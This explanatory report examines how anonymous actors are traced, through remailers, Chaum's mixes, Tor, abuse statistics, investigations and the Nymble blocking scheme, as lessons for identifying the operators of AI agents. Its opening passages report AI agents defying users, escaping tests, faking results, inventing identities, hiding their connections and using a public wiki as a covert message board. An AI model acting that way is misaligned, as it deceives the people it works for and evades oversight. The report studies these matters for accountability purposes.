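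An operator that did not know what its agent was doing may still face the legal question of whether it should have known. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests that what an agent understood about its targets may affect how investigators judge whether the operator could have foreseen the act, how well it supervised the agent, and what it did after detection. The firm adds that the agent's understanding does not by itself settle any legal test of intent. AISI's conduct after detection counts in its favour, because it stopped its runs within the hour and notified those affected. Foreseeability is likely to change with time, and a laboratory that runs the same test today would struggle to say, as AISI could in August 2026, that it had not anticipated such behaviour. It is unclear whether anyone will ask a court to decide. The Cabinet Office, which oversees AISI, did not immediately answer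 The Record's question about whether anyone had contacted law enforcement over possible offences under the Computer Misuse Act.

Monitoring also creates evidence against whoever does it. If operators are liable only for what they knew, careless ones have a reason not to monitor their agents. AISI could reconstruct its agents' behaviour because it had kept complete records and employed people to watch its network, which led to a detailed public account of its own mistakes. MJ Rathbun's operator had no obligation to keep records or monitor the agent, and deleted the machine.

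### Cases that no operator disclosed

The three incidents are known in such detail because their operators came forward, so they cannot show how often operators do. All three operators were also institutions with reputations to protect and somebody above them to answer to. Two of the incidents happened in security tests with safeguards removed, conditions very different from those of an agent that someone runs at home. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. That count is evidence that misbehaviour is common enough to study, but it does not show how outsiders can find an operator who stays silent.

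In another OpenAI case, in late August 2026, researchers looking for stray agents on the open web found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, according to Reuters. The agents had been using the wiki as a message board. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, tbreak reports. Public server logs showed that much of the traffic came through Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses, and the researchers observed repeated visits by OpenAI employees after the activity began.

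None of these clues is conclusive alone, since anyone can choose a name or rent a Microsoft server. Together they were enough to attribute the activity to OpenAI, which acknowledged it. The researchers were helped by the wiki's public logs and by agents that made little effort to hide their origin. AISI's agent, with its invented people and concealed connection, would have left them far fewer clues.

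OpenAI said that it had acted in good faith and disclosed relevant incidents. But Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters that the company had not contacted him. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that by 10 September a group of volunteers had found likely agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high-school chemistry class. Most of the finds were small, and many lacked independent confirmation. On most of the newly found sites, the volunteers could read the agents' posts but could not tell who had been running the agents.

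## Anonymous remailers from 1993 to 2012

People had a similar problem with email long before AI agents existed. In the 1990s, anyone could send mail or post to a public forum through an anonymous remailer, a relay of the kind Froomkin described, which removed the sender's address. Someone who received a threat this way could see which remailer had sent it but not who had written it. The most popular remailer kept a record of its users' identities, but its successors did not.

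### The table at anon.penet.fi

Johan Helsingius, a computer consultant in Helsinki, started anon.penet.fi in 1993 after an argument on a Finnish newsgroup, a public forum on Usenet, where some people wanted everyone to post under a real name. Helsingius thought nobody could enforce that, and spent about two days writing the first version of his server to prove it. By the time he closed it in 1996, it had almost 700,000 registered users and handled about 10,000 messages a day, according to Ius Mentis, a website on law and technology.

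The server replaced each sender's address with a code, such as an144108@anon.penet.fi. It also stored the real address beside the code in a database so that replies could reach the sender, according to the press release *Johan Helsingius Gets Injunction in Scientology Case* (1996). In Froomkin's terms this was traceable pseudonymity, and Helsingius was the only intermediary who could trace users. Mazières and Kaashoek (1998), in *The Design, Implementation and Operation of an Email Pseudonym Server*, point out that an intruder could expose every user by breaking into one machine. Young (1996), in *REM_ail*, passed on a Village Voice article by Dave Mandl that described the database as "just begging to be subpoenaed".

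The Church of Scientology twice targeted the remailer anon.penet.fi. In early 1995, a Finnish lawyer for the Church told the Helsinki police that a user had stolen a file from one of its computers in California. According to Newman's *The Church of Scientology vs. anon.penet.fi* (1996), the police came with a search warrant, and on 8 February Helsingius gave them the address behind the pseudonym an144108, which was an alumni account at Caltech. Private investigators for the Church arrived at Caltech the same day. Caltech refused to tell them whose account it was, but told Los Angeles police detectives, who promised to keep the name confidential. Newman, who was critical of the Church, thinks later events show that the Church contacted the user soon afterwards.

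The following year, in a copyright investigation, the police asked for the identities of two more users, who had posted secret Scientology scriptures. Helsingius refused. He argued that the Finnish constitution protected confidential messages and that the police could not breach that protection over a minor offence. He also mentioned that the authorities of an Asian country were seeking the identity of a user who had criticised a former government minister. On 22 August 1996, the Helsinki District Court ordered him to comply. It held that a witness may not withhold what he knows, and that the law did not protect messages sent to a public newsgroup. The second reason seems weak, because a writer can publish a text and still keep their name confidential.

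Three days later, the British newspaper The Observer accused the remailer of carrying child pornography. The Finnish police investigated and found the claim groundless. *Johan Helsingius closes his Internet remailer* (1996), Helsingius's 30 August statement announcing the closure, reports that Sergeant Kaj Malmberg confirmed Helsingius had restricted the server a year earlier so that it could not transmit pictures. An Associated Press story in the Roanoke Times, *Child Porn Allegations Prompt Closing of `Remailer'* (1996), attributed the closure to the newspaper's allegations. Helsingius blamed the court ruling alone, though he also complained in his statement that unjustified accusations had affected his job and private life.

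A higher court suspended the order in September, but he kept the service closed. In June 1997 that court upheld the order, according to *Julf ordered to reveal anon IDs* (1997), a message sent to a mailing list through another anonymous remailer. The closure also affected people who had used the server for other purposes, including a British suicide-prevention group that had relied on it to reach people who would not give their names.

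### Chaum's mix

Fifteen years before the closure, the American cryptographer David Chaum had worked out how to do without the table. *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms* (Chaum, 1981) describes a computer called a mix, which hides who is writing to whom even from someone who can watch every message on the network. The mix relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's public key but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it.

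Suppose that Alice wants to write to Bob. She locks her message M with Bob's key Ka, adds his address A, and locks the whole packet again with the mix's key K1. Each time, she includes a string of random characters, R0 or R1. The mix removes the outer layer:

K1(R1, Ka(R0, M), A) → Ka(R0, M), A

The eavesdropper sees the left-hand packet enter the mix and the right-hand packet leave, but the two look nothing alike. Without the random string R1, the eavesdropper could encrypt each outgoing packet with the mix's public key and see which incoming packet the result matched.

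If the mix forwarded each packet as it arrived, an eavesdropper could match incoming and outgoing packets by time, even though they are encrypted. The mix therefore waits until it has a batch of packets, all of the same size, and sends them out in alphabetical order. It also discards repeats, because the eavesdropper could otherwise copy Alice's packet, submit it again, and watch for the outgoing packet that appeared twice.

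The mix's operator still knows that Alice wrote to Bob. To prevent this, Alice can send her message through several mixes run by different people, adding a layer of encryption for each. The first operator knows that the packet came from Alice, and the last knows that it is going to Bob. All the operators would have to pool their secrets to connect the two, so the link stays hidden if just one of them is honest.

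Bob can reply because Alice's message includes her address, encrypted in layers that only the mixes can remove. Bob attaches the encrypted address to his reply without being able to read it. Like Helsingius's table, this lets replies reach Alice, but no single person can look her up.

According to Linux Magazine's *Anonymous Email with Mixmaster*, the cypherpunks, a loose group of programmers who promoted cryptography to protect privacy, based their remailers on Chaum's paper. The early ones, called Cypherpunk or type-1 remailers, used layers of encryption, but messages varied in size and an attacker could resend copies of them. Mixmaster, the type-2 design, made messages the same size, rejected repeats and reordered messages more thoroughly. However, it offered no way to reply to a hidden sender, so it could not support a lasting pseudonym with its own mailbox. Mixminion, a design from 2003,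 restored replies with single-use return addresses. All of these could hold a message for hours, which is tolerable for email but not for browsing the web. Onion routing, the method behind Tor, keeps the layers of encryption but forwards traffic immediately.

### How much a batch hides

A batch of 100 messages does not necessarily hide a sender among 100 people. An observer may have other reasons to suspect some of them. Serjantov and Danezis, in *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity*, therefore proposed measuring anonymity by entropy, which takes into account how probable each sender is. If the observer gives the possible senders probabilities p₁ to p_N, the entropy is

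H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + p_N log₂ p_N)

The result is in bits. One bit is the uncertainty that a yes-or-no answer removes when both answers are equally likely.

Suppose that 100 people each put a message into a batch, and one of the messages that comes out is a bomb threat. An observer who knows nothing else gives each person a probability of 1/100, so the entropy is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the threat mentions a grievance that only three of the senders are likely to share, the observer might give those three a probability of 30% each and divide the remaining 10% equally among the other 97. The three then contribute 3 × 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3), or about 1.56 bits, and the 97 contribute 0.1 × log₂ 970, or about 0.99. The total is about 2.6 bits, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely people, even though the mix worked perfectly.

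The measure is an average, so it can be too reassuring. If the observer thinks there is a 50% chance that one person sent the threat and divides the rest equally among the other 99, the entropy is about 4.3 bits. That is equivalent to about 20 equally likely suspects, which understates the suspicion on the first person. For anyone who had Helsingius's table, the uncertainty about which address was behind a code was zero bits, however many users he had.

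### Dealing with abuse at nym.alias.net

People who run a server with anonymous users have to deal with abuse without knowing who is responsible. David Mazières and Frans Kaashoek ran one such server, nym.alias.net, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It opened in June 1996 and had between 2,000 and 3,000 active accounts.

The server gave each user a lasting email address, or "nym". For each nym, it stored a public key and a reply block. It used the key to check the owner's digital signature on outgoing mail. The reply block was a return address encrypted in layers, like Chaum's, and the server could read only the address of the first remailer in the chain. This untraceable pseudonymity had drawbacks. When a distressed teenager discussed suicide in a newsgroup from a nym, the administrators could not have identified the writer even if they had wanted to.

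More than 200 users of the service answered an anonymous survey. Some lived under repressive governments, and others wanted to discuss alcoholism or depression without risking their jobs. A surprising number just wanted a free email address. The survey probably underrepresents people who abused the service, since they had little reason to answer.

The administrators found high-volume abuse fairly easy to control. The server disabled any account that exceeded a daily limit on mail. When somebody sent a pyramid scheme to tens of thousands of people, so many replied angrily that the account exceeded the limit and the server disabled it. The server also counted recent messages from each sender to stop people flooding it with mail, but kept the counts only in memory so that they could not later become a list of users. Another attacker forged hundreds of requests for the help file in other people's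 names, which flooded those people with unwanted copies. The administrators had no logs to trace the forger, so they changed the server to include each request's headers in its reply. The victims could then see which network the forgeries came from and complain to it, and the attacks soon subsided.

To deal with harassment, the administrators let recipients block anonymous mail from the ordinary Mixmaster remailer on the same machine. They were ready to offer the same for nyms but never had to in two years. They refused to filter messages by content, partly because they thought people would abuse the service to get their critics filtered out. They also never closed a nym for bad behaviour, because readers could easily filter out one lasting name, and an owner who lost it might have come back in a form that was harder to filter.

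People abused the nym server considerably less than the Mixmaster remailer. Mazières and Kaashoek suggest that this was because nyms were harder to set up and because a pseudonym appeals less to harassers than full anonymity. Both explanations are plausible, but the administrators had no way to separate their effects, and they mostly learned of abuse from complaints.

Someone caused the worst trouble by forging newsgroup posts in the names of certain internet providers' customers, in forums where advertisers collected addresses. The customers received floods of junk mail and blamed the remailers, some of which closed because of the complaints. People telephoned the technical contact for MIT's network at home in the middle of the night. When the administrators stopped anonymous posts from carrying an arbitrary sender's address, the attacker switched to posting lists of real addresses. The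 administrators responded by posting even more fake addresses. They never learned whether the attacker was trying to hurt the advertisers or to get the remailers shut down.

Eventually someone allegedly posted child pornography from a nym, and the FBI sent a subpoena. Mazières and Kaashoek handed over the reply block, which could help identify the poster only if the FBI also subpoenaed the remailers in the chain. The agents did not seize the server or ask the administrators to start keeping logs. Mazières and Kaashoek rightly conclude that the service "easily survived the abuse", but it offered little help to a victim who wanted to find the person responsible.

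### The Pittsburgh bomb threats

In spring 2012, someone sent bomb threats to the University of Pittsburgh through remailers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Resident of Ireland Charged with Making Email Bomb Threats to Pitt Campus* (2012), more than 40 emails between 30 March and 21 April led to over 100 evacuations. The University Times' *Scottish nationalist indicted in emailed bomb threats* (2012) reports that the university spent more than $300,000 on its response.

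The FBI traced some of the emails to a server in New York that belonged to the European Counter Network, an Italian activist group. The hosting provider, May First/People Link, told the FBI in response to a subpoena that the server was running Mixmaster. On 18 April, agents seized the server anyway. It also hosted more than 300 email accounts and between 50 and 80 mailing lists for people with no connection to the threats, according to Riseup's *FBI seizes server providing anonymous remailer and many other services from colocation*, a joint statement with May First. The seizure took all of these accounts and lists offline. The remailer had kept no logs. Six more threats arrived the next day, and the FBI later returned the server.

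EFF, a digital rights organisation that had helped May First with the subpoena, said the seizure had "zero" effect on the investigation. EFF was not neutral, and it wrote before anyone had been charged. Still, nothing prosecutors later made public suggests the server helped them.

Even a remailer that keeps no logs has a private key, which may be useful to investigators. On 24 April, Austrian police copied the disk of another remailer at the request of the US authorities. Its administrator, Christian Mock, explained in Softpedia's *FBI Pays Visit to Austrian Remailer in Connection to Bomb Threats* that anyone with the key could decrypt messages to his remailer that they had already intercepted. He destroyed the old keys and made new ones. The copied keys would have let investigators remove only one layer of encryption from a message sent through several remailers, and only if someone had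 recorded the message in transit.

The threats had already stopped by then, with the last one sent on the morning of 21 April. The sender had demanded that the university withdraw a $50,000 reward for information. The chancellor, Mark Nordenberg, ignored a crude first demand, but in a later email the sender offered to prove they were behind the threats by sending none for 24 hours. No threats came, and Nordenberg withdrew the reward. The sender had proved control of the threats without giving a name, much as Shambaugh later asked MJ Rathbun's operator to do.

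In August, a grand jury indicted Adam Busby, a Scottish nationalist living in Dublin with a history of hoax threats. The federal prosecutor, David Hickton, said that Busby had been a suspect since mid-April and that investigators had served search warrants on internet companies in the United States and Europe. London's counterterrorism police had helped get information from abroad. Hickton withheld the details to protect future cases. Ten years later, Radziwon reported in *‘Really came together’* that, according to Hickton, investigators had traced the threats to the original IP address.

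How investigators got past the remailers is still not public. Busby may have sent a message carelessly, or they may have combined records from companies at either end of the chain. His history probably helped too, since it would have made him stand out among otherwise equally likely senders. An FBI official had compared the task to finding a single grain of sand on the beaches of the East Coast, but Mixmaster's lack of logs did not make its users impossible to find.

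Busby later told a Scottish newspaper that he alone was responsible, according to *Accused Pitt bomb threatener reportedly claims responsibility* (Levine, 2014). He never stood trial for the threats in the United States. In 2017 a Scottish court refused to extradite him because he was bedridden with multiple sclerosis and had dementia, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported. Investigators had linked the emails to a legal person, but only withdrawing the reward had stopped the threats.

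### From remailers to a registry of agents

A registry that links each agent to its operator would be like Helsingius's table, but with verified names. His table contained only email addresses, so in 1995 the investigators still had to get a name from Caltech, which turned the Church's private detectives away. Including names would remove that obstacle, which would help people with good claims but endanger whistleblowers. Much would depend on who may request a name and on what grounds, since in Helsinki a suspected copyright offence was enough to obtain an address.

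A registry also contains only the people who register. Riseup argued that criminals had better ways to hide than Mixmaster, such as stolen phones and hijacked computers. The rival who ordered a smear could likewise avoid a registry of agents by using a stolen account or running a model at home. A registry could still help, because a lot of the harm may come from careless operators who would have registered, as the resident whose agent confused two electricians probably would have.

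Only some of the controls at nym.alias.net would work on AI agents. A website can limit how much an agent posts, or let people block it, without knowing who runs it. But Mazières and Kaashoek also relied on new accounts taking human effort to create, and suggested that users might have to type text from distorted images if abuse got worse. An agent can repeatedly generate keys and answer confirmation emails without human effort, and current models can read distorted text.

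The remailers' main solution, getting rid of the table, would not work for a registry of AI agents. The remailers needed the table only to deliver replies, whereas a registry exists so that someone can trace the agents. The remaining choice is how to divide the power to look people up. China's identity service for agents, for instance, splits tracing between two agencies.

Chaum's 1981 paper has a more elaborate version, an early form of identity escrow, in which a third party can reveal who is behind a pseudonym only under set conditions. Applicants identify themselves to an authority and each submit a new public key to serve as a pseudonym, encrypted in layers for a series of mixes. The authority passes the accepted applicants' keys through the mixes, which decrypt them and publish them in sorted order. Anyone can check that a pseudonym belongs to an accepted applicant, but even the authority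 cannot tell which one. If the authority accepts only one application from each person, nobody can return under a second name. If someone defaults on a debt, the mixes can each disclose the random string for that person's entry, which links it to its application without exposing anyone else.

Because the arrangement requires every mix to cooperate, it protects people from a single corrupt administrator or court order. But one administrator can also make the whole list untraceable by destroying the keys, as Mock did in Austria.

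## Tor, where no one holds a list of users

Tor, which went into service in October 2003, applies the remailers' layered encryption to ordinary internet traffic, without the delays. It sends the traffic through three volunteer-run relays, so the website receives the last relay's IP address instead of the visitor's. When Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson described the design in *Tor* (2004), the network had 32 relays and sometimes several hundred users. By 2017 it had more than two million users a day.

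No Tor relay has information on both who a user is and which site they are visiting, so no one has a table like Helsingius's that a court could demand.

### Building a circuit

Suppose Alice wants to read a forum. Her Tor software downloads the public list of relays and picks three, whose owners are Bob, Carol and Dave. It needs a separate secret key for each relay and has to get these keys without revealing Alice's address to Carol or Dave.

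Alice's software first sets up a shared key with Bob. It picks a secret number x and, using a publicly known number g, sends Bob the value gˣ, encrypted so that only he can read it. Bob picks his own secret number y and sends back gʸ. Both sides can now calculate the same key, K₁ = gˣʸ, which an eavesdropper cannot feasibly do. Alice's software then sends a new value to Carol through Bob, and Carol's answer comes back the same way. Alice and Carol now share a key, K₂, that Bob cannot calculate. The software repeats the exchange through Bob and Carol to set up a third key, K₃, with Dave.

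As with Chaum's mixes, the software encrypts a request M in layers:

K₁(K₂(K₃(M)))

Bob removes the outer layer, Carol the next and Dave the last, and Dave's relay contacts the forum. Bob knows Alice's address but sees only that her traffic goes to Carol. Carol knows only Bob and Dave. Dave knows which forum somebody is reading, and can read the request if the forum's site is unencrypted, but he doesn't know that it came from Alice. The reply travels back along the same path, with each relay adding a layer, and only Alice has all three keys needed to remove them.

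A Tor relay throws away a circuit's keys when the circuit closes, so its disk, unlike the remailer's disk that Austrian police copied in 2012, would not help anyone decrypt old traffic. A court would have to reach several operators, possibly in different countries, while the circuit was still open. Dingledine and colleagues had in mind a recent warning from 2003, when a German court forced another anonymity service, Java Anon Proxy, to build a back door into its relays.

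Websites can hide their location too. The owner of a hidden service, or onion service, chooses a few relays to receive messages for it. A visitor sends a message through one of them, naming another relay as a meeting point, and both sides build circuits to that relay. They can then exchange data without either learning the other's IP address.

### Watching both ends

Tor's designers acknowledged that it would not stop an observer who can see both ends of a circuit. Tor does not batch traffic, so a burst from Alice's computer reaches the forum a moment later with much the same timing and volume. Tor cuts the data into cells of 512 bytes, which hides the size of each message, but an observer can still count the cells. If such an observer already suspects that Alice is visiting the forum, they can confirm it "with high probability", according to Dingledine and colleagues. Tor should do better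 against someone who has no suspect and is trying to work out where to look.

One way to see both ends is to run relays. If an adversary controls a share a of the network's entry capacity and a share b of its exit capacity, and Alice's software picks relays in proportion to capacity, the chance that one circuit begins and ends with the adversary is

a × b

An adversary with 10% of Tor's entry capacity and 10% of its exit capacity can match 1% of the traffic entering the network to the traffic leaving it. The share is the same with 5% of the entry capacity and 20% of the exit capacity. "Tor: The Second-Generation Onion Router" (2004) gives a simpler estimate, in which an adversary with m of the N relays can match at most (m/N)² of the traffic, so someone with 4 of the original 32 relays could have matched about 1.6%. An adversary could match more by running an exit that accepts traffic other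 exits refuse.

If the adversary has a 1% chance of controlling both ends of any one circuit, its chance of controlling both ends of at least one of 100 independent circuits is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The 2004 software considered changing circuits once a minute. Tor's developers later had each user keep the same entry relay, now called a guard, for long periods. Alice then has a 10% chance of choosing a hostile guard. If she does, at least one of her next 100 circuits will almost certainly end at a hostile exit too (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰ is more than 99.99%). If she doesn't, this adversary cannot match any of her traffic until she changes guard. Her overall risk across the 100 circuits falls from 63% to about 10%, but the tenth of users who choose a hostile guard are almost certain to be exposed.

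Many observers can see traffic entering or leaving Tor without running a relay. Alice's employer or internet provider can see her connection to Tor, and the forum can see the traffic that comes out.

### How much of the traffic is abusive

Nobody can simply look up what Tor's users do, so researchers rely on indirect measures, and these give very different impressions.

In *The potential harms of the Tor anonymity network cluster disproportionately* (2020), Eric Jardine, Andrew Lindner and Gareth Owenson used data from Tor entry relays to estimate that about 6.7% of Tor users in an average country visit hidden services on an average day. The figure was about 7.8% in politically free countries and 4.8% in those that are not free. They treat these visits as a sign of probable misuse because earlier studies found that much of the traffic to hidden services went to drug markets and child abuse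 sites, as Lindner explains in *Which Countries Visit the Most Hidden Services Sites?*

This is a rough proxy, with errors in both directions. Facebook and the BBC have run onion versions of their sites, and a reader in a censored country who uses one counts as a probable wrongdoer. Someone who uses Tor to harass people on an ordinary forum counts as a good user, so the figure is little help in measuring that kind of harm, which is the kind the electrician suffered.

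The share of onion services that carry abuse material is higher. *Investigating child sexual abuse material availability, searches, and users* cites a 2013 survey that found it on 206 of 1,171 onion services (17.6%), and later measurements in which such sites drew the most visits. These numbers are compatible with the 6.7% because most Tor users never visit an onion service.

For harm to ordinary websites, the best evidence comes from complaints. Singh, Nithyanand and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing the Nature and Dynamics of Tor Exit Blocking*, collected about three million emails that people had sent to the operators of exit relays since 2010. Nearly all of them were automated copyright notices to one large operator, and more than a million came from a single address. The 8,370 others were mostly about machines attacking machines:

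| Complaint | Share of the 8,370 |
|---|---|
| Network abuse, such as floods of traffic | 38.0% |
| Attempts to break into accounts or systems | 26.5% |
| Automated scanning | 14.2% |
| Spam | 9.0% |
| Harassment, including threats and obscenity | 1.1% |
| Other or unreadable | 11.3% |

Harassment therefore accounts for fewer than 90 emails. That is probably a severe undercount, because people who are threatened on a forum usually don't see the IP address the threat came from, while network administrators who see an attack know how to find out who runs the address behind it.

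Singh and colleagues also ran ten exit relays and received about 5.6 complaints a day for roughly 3,050 simultaneous users, or 182 a day per 100,000 users. The rate at three other operators' exits was much lower, between about 0.3 and 16. The number of complaints doesn't measure the amount of abuse, because one email may cover thousands of attempts to guess a password.

Companies that count requests find far higher rates of abuse. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, reported that 94% of requests from Tor were malicious. Mike Perry of the Tor Project, the organisation behind the software, questioned whether Cloudflare had counted as malicious every request from any relay that had ever sent a malicious one. Even an accurate count would look bad, because automated tools send so many requests. If 99 people make 10 requests each and one person runs a scanner that makes 2,000, then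 1% of the users send 67% of the requests.

### Blocking everyone who uses Tor

Websites cannot tell one Tor user from another, so they often block or hinder all of them. Excluding blacklists that include Tor relays as a matter of policy, Singh and colleagues found 88% of exit relays on at least one commercial blacklist, compared with 0.3% of a large university's addresses. One of the policy-based lists added all ten of the team's new relays within three hours of launch, before users had much time to abuse them. Limiting the kinds of traffic a relay would carry made no detectable difference to blacklisting.

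The team then loaded the front pages of the 500 most popular websites through Tor. About 20% of the attempts were blocked or met an extra hurdle, such as a puzzle to prove the visitor was human. Trying to log in raised the rate by 7.5 percentage points on the sites where the team could test it.

In about 2021, Pingle and Roos repeated the exercise with the top 1,000 sites for *Measuring accessibility of popular websites while using Tor*. They found blocking on 25.8% of home pages, and on 31.7% of sites when they included three more pages from each. Blocking may well have increased, but the two studies are hard to compare. Pingle and Roos used only four exit relays, all in the Netherlands, and counted sites that blocked all four, whereas Singh and colleagues counted individual page loads through about a hundred relays.

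Wikipedia shows what a site may lose by blocking Tor. It has tried to keep Tor users from editing since at least 2005, but for years some still got through. In *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?*, Tran, Hill and colleagues (2019) looked for unregistered edits made from IP addresses that were Tor exits at the time. They found 11,363 in the English edition between 2007 and 2018. They compared these with equal numbers of edits from the same months by unregistered users without Tor, by people making their first edit from an account, and by established account holders.

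The Tor edits were worse by the usual measure, which is how often other editors undo an edit. Between 2007 and 2013, editors undid 41% of the Tor edits to articles, compared with 30% of edits by other unregistered users, 35% by first-time account holders and 5.5% by established ones. Some editors may have undone good work just because it came through Tor, so the team also judged a sample of edits by hand without knowing who had made each one. They rated 70.1% of the Tor edits as harmless or better, compared with 72.1% for other unregistered users and 64.6% for first-time account holders. The Tor figure was not statistically significantly different from either of the other two.

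Most of the gap in the first measure came from edit wars, in which people repeatedly undo one another's changes. Wikipedia forbids anyone to do this more than three times on a page in 24 hours. The team found 30 clear breaches through single Tor addresses and 102 possible ones by people who seemed to be switching between exits. They found only 13 when they searched around the three comparison samples. Tor attracted a small group who wanted to get around that rule, while other Tor edits survived about as often as newcomers' edits.

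These editors were not a random sample of Tor users, because they had to find a gap in the block and the team could not see anyone who used Tor while logged in. A companion study, *A Forensic Qualitative Analysis of Contributions to Wikipedia from Anonymity Seeking Users* (2019), also found through close reading that many of the edits fitted the site's norms. Both studies make it hard to defend the block on the grounds that Tor users have nothing to contribute. But they don't show that lifting it would be safe, because determined vandals might return once editing through Tor became easy.

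### How investigators found people anyway

Ross Ulbricht used the name Dread Pirate Roberts to run Silk Road, a drug market that opened as a hidden service in 2011. Gary Alford, a US tax investigator, searched the web for the earliest mentions of the site and found that someone called "altoid" had advertised it on a forum about psychedelic mushrooms. Later in 2011, altoid posted a job advertisement on a Bitcoin forum and gave an email address containing Ulbricht's full name. In October 2013, agents arrested Ulbricht in a San Francisco library and seized his laptop while he was logged in to the market and chatting with an undercover agent. The laptop contained a journal and years of messages.

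How the FBI found Silk Road's server is less certain. An agent testified in writing that the login page had leaked the server's real address, which led the FBI to a data centre in Iceland. Several security researchers doubted the technical details of his account. The judge never had to resolve this, because Ulbricht would not claim the server as his own and so could not object to the search. A jury convicted him in 2015, and President Trump pardoned him ten years later.

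In December 2013, Eldo Kim, a Harvard student, used Tor and a disposable email service to send the university bomb threats in order to get out of a final exam. According to the FBI's affidavit, information from the email service indicated that the sender had used Tor, and Harvard's logs showed that Kim had connected to Tor over the campus wireless network in the hours before the threats arrived. This was a crude version of watching both ends of a Tor connection. As Dingledine and colleagues had written, Tor does not try to hide who is connected to it, and few people on one campus were likely to be using it that morning. The logs did not prove that Kim had written the emails, but Kim confessed when agents asked.

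The third case, Playpen, was a hidden service for sharing child abuse images. The FBI took over its server in February 2015 and kept the site running from Virginia for about two weeks. When visitors logged in, the server sent their computers code that exploited a flaw in the Tor browser and reported their real IP addresses to the FBI over an ordinary connection. Agents could then ask internet providers for the subscribers' names. The operation collected more than 8,000 addresses in 120 countries, according to a later court hearing.

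A single magistrate judge in Virginia had authorised all of this. Defendants objected that federal rules generally let a magistrate approve searches only within her own district, while their computers were across the country. They also argued that one warrant for thousands of unnamed people was too broad, and that it was seriously wrong for the government to distribute the images itself. Many judges agreed that the warrant broke the rule on districts, and a few threw out the evidence. The federal appeals courts generally allowed the evidence, often because the agents had relied on the warrant in good faith. The rules changed in December 2016 to let magistrates approve remote searches beyond their districts when someone has used technology to hide a computer's location.

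Defendants also wanted to inspect the code to check that it had collected only what the warrant allowed. In the case of Jay Michaud, a school employee in Washington State, the FBI refused to hand over the part that broke into the browser. The judge excluded the evidence, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2017 to keep the method secret. A technique that identifies Tor users is valuable to investigators partly because nobody has fixed the flaw it uses, so they have a reason not to explain it in court.

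None of these investigators needed a list of Tor's users. Still, Ulbricht and Playpen's visitors kept returning to the same service, which gave investigators time to prepare, and Kim used a network whose operator kept logs and had an obvious motive to check them. The cases are much less encouraging for someone who wants to trace a single malicious post from an unknown place, such as one libelling an electrician, because police are unlikely to spend months or use an undisclosed software flaw to find its author.

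### Relay operators who took the blame

The address in a victim's logs is that of the last relay. Dingledine and colleagues foresaw that people would mistake relays for the source of the abuse, and that the volunteers who run them might tire of explaining Tor to angry administrators. Some volunteers have had to explain Tor to the police.

In 2016, Seattle detectives went to the home of David Robinson, a privacy activist, because someone had sent child abuse material through his Tor exit relay. They searched his computers, found nothing and left without arresting him. The relay's IP address was on Tor's public list, and a free tool called ExoneraTor shows whether an IP address was a relay on a given date.

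In April 2017 the Russian authorities arrested Dmitry Bogatov, a mathematics teacher in Moscow, over posts that called for violence at a protest. The posts had come through a Tor relay he ran, and posts under the same pseudonym continued while he was in custody. He spent more than three months in jail and several more under house arrest before the authorities dropped the case in 2018.

In 2014, a court in Graz convicted William Weber, an Austrian operator of a Tor exit relay, over abuse images that had passed through it. The court relied partly on chat messages in which he had seemed to welcome such use, so the conviction does not establish that an operator is liable just for running a relay.

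Punishing Tor relay operators would do little for victims, because a well-run relay keeps no record that could identify the sender. It would mostly reduce the number of exit relays, which would concentrate the remaining traffic on fewer machines and make it easier to watch.

### Nymble, or blocking someone without learning who they are

*Nymble* (Tsang, Kapadia and colleagues, 2011) describes a way for a website to recognise and block a vandal who returns through Tor, without letting the site track anyone else.

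The system has two managers, which different organisations should run. It divides each day into short periods, for example 288 periods of five minutes. A user who wants to edit Wikipedia goes through these steps:

1. The user connects to the **pseudonym manager** directly, without Tor. This manager sees the user's IP address and computes a pseudonym from the address, the date and a secret key. The same address always gets the same pseudonym that day. The manager does not learn which site the user wants to visit.
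2. The user connects to the **nymble manager** through Tor, shows the pseudonym and asks for access to Wikipedia. This manager returns 288 tickets that work only there, one for each period. It does not learn the user's address.
3. Before editing, the user's software downloads Wikipedia's blacklist and checks whether the user is on it. If so, it disconnects without showing a ticket. Otherwise, it presents the ticket for the current period. Wikipedia cannot tell whether two tickets from different periods belong to the same person.
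4. If the user vandalises a page, Wikipedia sends that ticket to the nymble manager as a complaint. The manager sends back a *seed*, a secret value from which Wikipedia can calculate all of that user's remaining tickets for the day and refuse them.

The seed lets Wikipedia recognise future tickets but not past ones, because of the way the system makes them. Each period's seed comes from the one before it through a one-way function f, which is easy to calculate forwards but not backwards, and a second one-way function g turns each seed into the recognisable part of the ticket:

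seedₜ₊₁ = f(seedₜ), ticketₜ = g(seedₜ)

Suppose someone vandalises a page at 10:02 and Wikipedia complains at 11:00. Wikipedia gets the seed for 11:00, runs f forwards and blocks the 156 tickets that remain until midnight. It cannot run f backwards to learn what else the person edited that morning. So a site can block people for any reason, even a bad one, without exposing what they did before. Bans end at midnight, partly because internet providers reassign addresses and the next person to get a blocked user's address shouldn't be blocked too.

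Nymble's users have to trust its two managers not to combine their records. One manager's records link addresses to pseudonyms, and the other's link pseudonyms to the sites they asked for. Together, the managers could work out which address asked for which site and trace a particular ticket to an address. Nymble could therefore become a form of identity escrow if a court could compel both managers to cooperate. A dishonest manager could also give an innocent user a blocked person's credentials, or let a blocked person back in.

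Nymble was fast enough for real websites. A server could check a ticket against a blacklist of 500 entries in less than a millisecond. Some of Nymble's designers also built BLAC and PEREA, which needed no trusted managers but were several orders of magnitude slower.

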